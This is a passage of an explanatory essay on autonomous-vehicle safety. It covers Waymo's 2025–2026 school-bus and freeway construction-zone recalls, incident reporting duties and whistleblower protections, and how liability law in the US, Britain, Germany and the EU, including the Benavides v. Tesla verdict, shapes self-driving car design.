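Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 it released software that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes classified itself as blocking the bus and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Both the rule about keeping clear of buses and the new prediction method were reasonable by themselves.

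Waymo set out the sequence of events in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The table adds the start of the federal investigation.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | The new software reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo finds through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such cases and identify the cause |
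| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee orders a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles receive the fix |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |

Much of this is good practice. Waymo's monitoring caught a case that had not led to a citation, and a committee used its power to interrupt the release schedule. But eight weeks passed between the first known case and the end of the repair, and the filing describes no limits on service during that time. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the fault between 25 September and 14 November.

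The repair also didn't end the violations. Austin's school district documented 19 and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal. In one Austin case, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required", Government Technology reported. It asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses. Waymo's cars were still driving in Austin at 7.55 on a school morning in January 2026, when a remote agent wrongly told one of them that a bus had no active signals. The NTSB mentions another case two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

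The remote agent's mistake and the fault in the recall were different causes of the same behavior. Engineers who close a case once they have corrected the code they found at fault may miss other causes, so they should close it only when cars have stopped passing school buses. In its November 2026 query, NHTSA asks what caused the later incidents, most of which happened after Waymo said every vehicle had the fix.

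### Waymo's removal from freeways

Waymo drove on California's freeways for years before offering public rides on them in November 2025, according to Paoletto. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. In *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026), Barmann quotes a passenger who described a car driving through cones and swerving around lorries, with police behind it. Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled the software in June. The fault could let a car enter a closed zone and continue "at speed", according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). A Waymo spokesperson called it "an area of improvement" in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026).

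The cars began returning to freeways at the end of July, after Waymo had updated the software (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) summarises recall documents that list eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Potter reports that three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 on 5 November, so the two accounts may or may not describe the same three cars. On 6 November, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Highway 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

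California's order took effect on 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, as saying that the cars were an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. Groveman added that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrective measures that followed the May incidents. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Highway 101 and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". That is hard to accept when there were 11 cases in under six weeks, particularly since Waymo had described more than a dozen others in its June filing.

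Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets and filed two further recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Rivers reports that each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns officers directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November. The other concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of November. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no date for a decision.

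The cars' return in July shows why a regulator should ask for numbers. As with passing cyclists, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 closures in a row without entering one to support a claim that they enter no more than 1 in 1,000. Waymo can collect some of these encounters on real freeways with a specialist at the wheel, and more in simulation. The tests should include closed ramps, rolling police blocks and lanes closed off by cones.

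### Whether a good crash record is an answer

Waymo often cites its crash record when it discusses such faults. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars had one twelfth as many injury crashes with pedestrians as human drivers, according to *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses*. Peña added that high standards also meant recognising when the cars should behave better. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses.

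The good crash record doesn't excuse a known fault that keeps recurring. An average can hide the danger to people working on a few closed roads. Human drivers also pass school buses, as five did in Austin in January, but a company that can correct its whole fleet with one update has less excuse for leaving the fault in place.

The absence of collisions in the 11 freeway incidents is weak evidence too. If each entry into a closed lane had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5% chance of 11 entries without one:

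0.76¹¹ = 0.05

The true chance is probably much lower, but 11 lucky outcomes cannot show that.

Waymo's supporters argue more convincingly that the ban could cause more injuries than it prevents if passengers who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway drive themselves instead. This would be persuasive if Waymo had shown that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, but its published comparisons leave freeways out. The ban also let Waymo keep operating on ordinary streets. The argument would be much stronger against an order that stopped the whole service, as happened to Cruise.

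California has since made it easier to restrict a service without closing it. This is useful because a regulator that can only close a service may wait too long to do so. Under rules announced in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV can restrict a company's locations, speeds, fleet size or weather conditions.

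### What companies must report

Federal reporting duties in the United States mostly concern crashes and defects. Under the version of NHTSA's standing general order that took effect in June 2025, an operator has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, deploys an airbag or involves a pedestrian or cyclist. Less serious crashes with more than $1,000 of damage go into a monthly report. Previously, operators had one day to report the most serious crashes. A manufacturer must also report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists. Because the deadline runs from that decision, a company has a reason to delay it.

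If a self-driving car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything, the company does not have to file a crash report, and it does not have to report the behavior as a defect until it decides that the behavior is one. NHTSA opened its school-bus investigation because of press coverage, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

California's April 2026 rules, some of which the state is phasing in, require companies to report mileage, system failures, hard braking and vehicles that get stuck, as well as collisions. The mileage figures will let outsiders calculate crash rates for companies that have not published their own. Hard braking is a useful sign of near misses, but tracking it would not detect a car that enters a construction site without braking hard.

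Police can reveal some of these cases. Since July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 in serious cases, according to Particle.news' *California Lets Police Ticket Driverless Cars, Clears Testing for Autonomous Trucks*. The notice is not a fine, but in ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*, Koopman says that a fine of a few hundred dollars means little to a big company, and that keeping score may be enough to motivate it. This depends on the DMV acting on the score and on an officer being there to see the violation.

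Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a vehicle's keeper to store data when the vehicle has an accident or nearly has one, when it swerves or changes lane unexpectedly, and when its remote supervisor intervenes. The federal motor transport authority can demand this data but doesn't receive it automatically. American regulators receive reports without having to ask, but these mainly cover crashes. A regulator would do best to receive automatic reports of crashes and serious traffic violations and to have the power to inspect stored data on near misses.

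### Engineers who raise concerns

Outsiders can miss faults that people inside the company already know about. One expert whom Milford and colleagues interviewed said that engineers have a duty to speak up even when they aren't allowed to do what they know is safe, and that other people's involvement does not excuse them. Another warned that junior staff may keep quiet for fear of being fired. A third considered the company responsible for mistakes, partly because other people would be checking the work. Sharing the checking is reasonable, but it allows everyone to assume that somebody else will raise the problem. At Cruise, more than 100 people knew about the dragging, but none of them made sure that the regulators knew.

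Raising concerns doesn't always help. On 13 March 2018, five days before the Tempe crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed executives and lawyers about the self-driving programme. Miller wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February, that some safety drivers seemed not to have been properly vetted or trained, and that "we shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles." The Information, a technology news site, published the warning that December.

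Nobody can show that acting on the email would have saved Elaine Herzberg. Large projects produce many warnings, and this email did not mention the braking delay that contributed to her death. But it contained figures that executives could have checked within a day, and it concerned the safety drivers the cars depended on. The company could not have repaired the software in the five days between the email and her death, but it could have taken the cars off the road while someone investigated.

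Lukasz Krupski, a former Tesla service technician in Norway, gave about 100 gigabytes of internal files to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which reported on them in May 2023. He said Tesla had dismissed him after he raised safety concerns at work. The files included more than 2,400 customer complaints about unintended acceleration and more than 1,500 about braking, some about cars that braked for no reason. Complaints don't prove defects, but the public had a strong interest in them, and Tesla had not published them. Tesla accused a disgruntled former employee of abusing his access to its systems. The leak also exposed personal data on more than 75,000 people, mostly current and former staff.

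American law protects employees of vehicle manufacturers, parts suppliers and dealers who report a safety defect to their employer or the government. Employees who suffer retaliation have 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor, which can order the company to reinstate them. But a complaint can take a long time, and future employers may hear of it. The law was written with traditional carmakers in mind, so employees of robotaxi operators and their contractors may be less sure that it covers them.

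NHTSA can also pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, if these exceed $1 million. In 2021 it awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. The same percentages of Cruise's $1.5 million penalty would be between $150,000 and $450,000. A whistleblower whose report leads to a prompt recall without a penalty receives nothing, even though that may be the best result for the public.

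The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Three months may be quick enough for accounting fraud, but the fleet in the earlier example would pass about 39 more school buses in that time. A self-driving company therefore needs someone on call who can restrict the service the same day.

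That person should be outside the reporter's chain of command and should answer every concern in writing, with reasons. If the engineer disagrees with the answer, a safety board should hear the dispute. The company should accept anonymous reports, but people will give their names more readily if they have seen earlier reports lead to changes, so managers can regularly tell staff how many concerns came in and what happened to each. If six months pass without a report, it is more likely that staff don't trust the channel than that the car has no problems.

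Aviation offers a model for getting people to report mistakes they would rather hide. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others, separately from the agency that enforces the rules. Those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar system for self-driving companies could collect reports from safety drivers who looked away and remote agents who gave a wrong answer, and warn other companies about the weaknesses those reports reveal. It should not protect deliberate concealment or replace the company's own duty to report.

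An engineer whose company ignores a serious danger has good reason to go to the regulator, even if no one has been hurt. It is best to get legal advice first and hand over only the documents that show the fault. Limiting the documents protects colleagues' personal data and helps an investigator find what matters.

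## Who is liable, and how liability shapes design

Civil liability is the legal duty to compensate people for harm, for example by paying the hospital bill of someone hit by a car. Regulators can fine a company or take its cars off the road, but these penalties don't compensate the injured person. Criminal liability means punishment by the state, such as a fine or prison. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame. A manager can deserve blame for an accident without owing compensation, and a company can owe compensation even when nobody was at fault.

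An injured person can usually claim compensation in two ways. For negligence, they must show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. For a product defect, they must show that the vehicle was less safe than it should have been, even if nobody was careless in making it.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed negligence as a formula in 1947. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability *P* of an accident multiplied by the loss *L* it would cause:

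B < P × L

In the earlier example of a fleet passing cyclists, waiting for a wider gap added 72,000 hours a year to passengers' trips and avoided harm equal to 0.52 deaths. At $20 an hour, the wait costs about $1.4 million. At $13 million a death, roughly the figure American transport officials use, it prevents about $6.8 million of harm. A company that refused to wait would be negligent by this test. Courts rarely do this calculation explicitly, but a lawyer for an injured cyclist would ask whether waiting would have cost less than the harm it prevented.

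Suppose a driverless car hits a nine-year-old girl near a school, as in Santa Monica, but this time the girl breaks her leg and has losses of $100,000. The car was below the speed limit and braked as soon as she appeared. Months earlier, an engineer had proposed a lower speed outside schools, and a manager had refused because it would lengthen journeys.

The manager probably deserves most of the moral blame. In a negligence claim, the company pays because employers are liable for their staff's carelessness. The girl's best evidence is the rejected proposal. If a California jury finds her 20% at fault for running out, her damages fall from $100,000 to $80,000. In a product liability claim, the manufacturer pays if she shows that the software should have slowed the car. A prosecutor would probably charge nobody, since driving below the speed limit and braking promptly is hard to present as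 a crime.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict on this kind of liability concerns driver assistance. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked SUV, pushing it into two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

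The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) sets out the pretrial evidence, much of which favoured Tesla. McGee had pressed the accelerator, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road, and the car had displayed a message that its cruise control would not brake. He accepted that watching the road was his job. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that he might have crashed even without Autopilot.

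Other evidence suggested that the design was at fault. The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it didn't brake or sound a warning about them. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere. In three months, the system had locked McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often regained access by pulling over, shifting into park and driving off again.

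Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. The word "foreseeable" matters because a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will pick up their phones.

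In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla owed its share of the compensation, plus punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

| | Total award | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
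| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, Fortune (2025) reported. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the case as pending in August.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The cap would reduce what Tesla owes from $243 million to about $170 million. Tesla (2025) argued that it should owe no punitive damages, or at most an amount equal to its share of the compensation, for a total of about $85 million.

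In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla argue that the jury punished the company for omitting three features that were not standard in 2019. These were a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The argument is good for the braking, because it would have caused more false alarms and one of the plaintiffs' experts never firmly concluded that the existing emergency brakes should have worked. It is weaker for the block on unsuitable roads. Such a block may not have been common, but the plaintiffs pointed out that Cadillac's Super Cruise already had one, and the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017.

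The defence law firm Wood Smith Henning & Berman thinks evidence about Tesla's marketing helped produce the large punitive award. McGee said Elon Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, but he had probably watched videos about the car, including one of people driving without using their hands.

Juries may not hear many more of these cases. In September 2026, Tesla avoided a jury trial by settling a lawsuit over a fatal 2023 crash into a parked fire engine (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*).

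### What the verdict means for a car without a driver

The verdict does not bind other courts, and much of the plaintiffs' case concerned a driver who trusted the car too much. A robotaxi has no driver to warn or monitor, or to share the fault as McGee did when the jury assigned him 67%. The company would therefore probably bear most or all of the fault unless another road user contributed. The argument about unsuitable roads is stronger against a robotaxi company, because it chooses where its cars drive.

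American courts have had few chances to decide how to judge a self-driving car. In 2018 a motorcyclist named Nilsson sued General Motors after a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt changed lanes and knocked him to the ground. He claimed that the car itself had driven negligently. The parties settled, so no court ruled on whether a car can be negligent.

### Laws written for self-driving cars

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* shifts responsibility for the driving to a company. Before a self-driving car can go on the road, ministers must authorise it and a company must act as its "authorised self-driving entity", which answers for how the car drives, according to the law firm Shoosmiths. The person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", generally commits no offence because of how the car drives itself. They must still keep it roadworthy and take over when it properly signals them to, according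 to PACTS's *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024).

The Act also protects someone who takes over just after the car has created a dangerous situation. They are not guilty of an offence that results from the car's driving if they then drive as a careful and competent driver would. This stops a company from escaping blame by handing back control a second before a crash. If nobody has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator oversees the journey. Carrilho notes that full implementation still needs secondary legislation and the government aims for 2027.

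In Britain, a separate 2018 law covers compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim first, so an injured pedestrian does not have to analyse the software. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The policy may exclude injuries to the insured person if they modified the software in ways the policy prohibits or knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

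Germany's 2021 law keeps the older principle that a vehicle's keeper pays for injuries the vehicle causes, even if the keeper did nothing wrong. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The law also requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch the road constantly, and the keeper must insure them. But the supervisor is personally answerable for mistakes in that job, and could become a scapegoat if the company gives them too many vehicles.

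The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in updates they control, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. If a careless driver and a defect both cause an injury, the victim can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which may then pursue the driver. Under such a rule, Tesla could have owed all $129 million of the compensation in the Benavides case, though EU law does not provide for punitive damages.

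In the United States, liability is mostly a matter of state law. About half the states had laws on automated vehicles by the end of 2024. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as its operator for traffic law. California's definition of an operator covers whoever turns the system on if the driver's seat is empty, and a lawyer might argue that this includes a passenger who taps "start ride". A Florida bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it, according to Electrek.

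Congress has not passed a comprehensive law on self-driving vehicles. The House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but a companion bill failed in the Senate after Democrats objected that it did too little about safety and liability. A new House bill with the same name, introduced in 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case and limit what states can regulate. Under existing federal law, meeting a safety standard does not by itself protect a manufacturer from a lawsuit.

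The girl with the broken leg would have to prove different things under each of these laws.

| Law | Who pays her | What she must show | Effect of her running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company | Carelessness or a defect | Can reduce the payment |
| Britain | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Can reduce the payment |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | That the car injured her while in operation | None, because children under ten are not responsible in motor accidents |
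| EU directive | The manufacturer | A defect that caused the injury | Can reduce the payment |

The United Nations regulates how countries approve vehicles, not who pays after a crash. Its existing regulation covers Level 3 lane-keeping systems, at up to 130 km/h since a 2022 amendment. In January 2026, a working party approved a much broader draft for automated driving systems and sent it forward for a vote in June. The new rules would take effect in early 2027 at the earliest, and would require manufacturers to have a safety case, an audited safety management system, and monitoring after release. Such rules can still affect liability, because under the EU directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

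### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People usually deserve blame only if they controlled what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end network passes too close to a cyclist because of an unnoticed pattern in the network's training data. The engineers did not choose that maneuver and could not have predicted it. The passenger had no control, and blaming the network would be pointless.

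The problem of many hands widens the gap, because each engineer can truthfully reply that their own setting was reasonable.

One answer is for the law to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. In Germany, the car's keeper pays no matter which engineer chose the setting, and a product claim concerns the car, so the cyclist does not have to find the right engineer. This works well for compensation, but whoever pays does not necessarily deserve blame. Martinho and colleagues distinguish accountability, which means having to explain what one did, from both compensation and blame. If a company settles every claim without an explanation, the cyclist may be compensated without learning why the car hit them.

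The moral gap is also smaller than it appears. Engineers know that a network will sometimes make mistakes, even if they may be unable to predict that it will hit a particular cyclist on a certain street. So they can deserve blame for releasing it with too little testing or for ignoring close passes. If everyone tested carefully and responded to warnings, perhaps nobody deserves blame for a crash that still happens, as with some accidents involving human drivers.

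### Whether a programmer could go to prison

Some of the Swiss experts worried about what would happen to them personally after a fatal collision. In principle, a prosecutor can charge a programmer, but would have to show that the programmer's conduct caused the death and was careless enough to be a crime. That is hard when dozens of people wrote and approved the software. English law requires gross negligence for this kind of manslaughter, whereas German law punishes causing death by ordinary negligence, so engineers have more reason to worry in Germany.

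In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Engineers can also face criminal charges. In 2017 an American court sentenced James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, to 40 months in prison for helping to cheat emissions tests. But Liang took part in a deliberate fraud, which is much easier to prosecute than a badly chosen threshold.

Dishonesty is therefore probably the greater danger for most engineers and managers. The British Act makes it a crime for an authorised company to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. The manager nominated to answer for that information can also be guilty. An engineer who reports a fault honestly and records an objection faces much less legal risk than one who edits the test results.

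An injured person can sometimes sue an engineer as well as the company, but rarely has much reason to, because the company has the money and the insurance. The engineer's job and reputation are usually at greater risk than their savings.

### How liability changes the design

After a crash, the company needs to establish what the car detected and who was in control. Martinho and colleagues found that BMW wrote in 2016 that cars would need a "black box" for this purpose. The UN regulation for Level 3 systems requires a record of when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. In the Key Largo crash, Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact. A recorder that stored only the system's status at the moment of impact would have made it look as if McGee had been driving without Autopilot.

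A recorder can also produce the best evidence against the company that owns it. In October 2025 the judge in the Benavides case sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, according to Electrek. The company had denied having certain data from the crash, but an outside researcher retrieved it. A regulator should therefore decide what the car records and how long the company keeps the data. Investigators and injured people also need a way to read it without the company's help.

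Liability also encourages companies to make their cars follow the letter of traffic law. British authorities may withdraw or suspend a car's authorisation if it commits any traffic infraction, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. To avoid this, a company may program its cars never to cross a solid line, even to pass a slow cyclist on an empty road. The Act allows some leeway, since it counts a car as driving "legally" if its risk of committing an infraction is acceptably low. But cautious lawyers will probably focus first on the threat of suspension, so engineers who want an exception will have to argue for it.

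Companies have reasons to avoid writing down how a car should behave in an unavoidable collision. Martinho and colleagues describe an argument that a manufacturer has three options. It can make the car swerve towards the smaller group, which saves lives but exposes the company to punitive damages for deliberately targeting someone. It can let the car continue, in which case more people die but the company owes only ordinary compensation. Or it can make the car try to avoid everyone, which carries the lowest liability but kills the most people if it fails.

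Suppose swerving would kill one person, continuing would kill three, and a failed attempt to avoid everyone would kill four. If the attempt works with probability *p*, the expected number of deaths is 4(1 − *p*), which is lower than the one death from swerving only if *p* is above 75%. At 90%, the attempt causes 0.4 deaths on average and is the best choice for both safety and liability. At 50%, it causes two on average, so swerving would be safer, but the company's lawyers would still prefer the attempt. Martinho and colleagues caution that the argument simplifies the law.

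A written comparison of costs and lives can also look terrible in court. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion against General Motors over a fuel-tank fire, though a judge later reduced the sum. The plaintiffs cited a 1973 memo in which an engineer valued each death in such fires at $200,000 and worked out a cost of $2.40 per car. Engineers need these comparisons to choose sensible precautions. If companies stop writing them down, colleagues can no longer check the choices that someone still has to make.

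A binding public rule for unavoidable collisions would help manufacturers, because the EU directive lets them defend themselves by showing that a defect resulted from following a legal requirement. Voluntary guidance gives no such protection, so a company that publishes its own crash policy takes a legal risk that a competitor without a published policy avoids.

### When the lowest-liability design is the safest

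Intel's promises clearly show the preference for low-liability designs that Martinho and colleagues found. The company, which then owned Mobileye, wrote that its system would always brake in time for a pedestrian unless that person ran "super-humanly fast". It also wanted rules for assigning fault to be set in advance, so that investigations could be short.

Designing cars to limit liability serves safety when the company has to pay for the harm its cars do and can prevent that harm at a reasonable cost. A team that expects a lawsuit after every collision with a cyclist has a financial reason to make its cars give cyclists more room. For the same reason, it could make them brake earlier, keep them off roads they handle badly or fit a second type of sensor.

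Liability fails as an incentive for safer design when the car can contribute to harm without the company having to pay. If another driver runs a red light and hits a robotaxi, a fault-based rule may make only that driver pay, even if the robotaxi could have prevented the injury by braking earlier. Nobody sues over a near miss that frightens a cyclist into giving up cycling. A robotaxi that waits for an hour behind a parked van may be acting lawfully, even if it holds up an ambulance.

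Germany's rule for keepers removes part of this problem. A keeper may have to pay when its car hits a child who runs into the road, even if the driving was faultless, so it benefits financially whenever the software avoids such a collision. This gives a company a reason to make its cars slow down outside schools, which it might lack if it were worried only about fault.

Manufacturers object that heavy liability could delay cars that would save lives. U.S. Chamber of Commerce lawyers call the Benavides judgment an "innovation tax". But a safer fleet has fewer crashes to pay for. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance and are liable for half of them. A fleet with Waymo's reported 82% reduction would have 18 over the same distance. Even if its owner paid for all 18, it would pay less in total than the human drivers unless its average payment were more than about 2.8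 times theirs.

Punitive damages can invalidate that calculation, since one award of $200 million could exceed the compensation for hundreds of ordinary injuries. This is a reasonable argument for limiting the size of punitive damages but a poor one for excusing companies from ordinary compensation, which someone injured by a car needs whether a person or a computer was driving.
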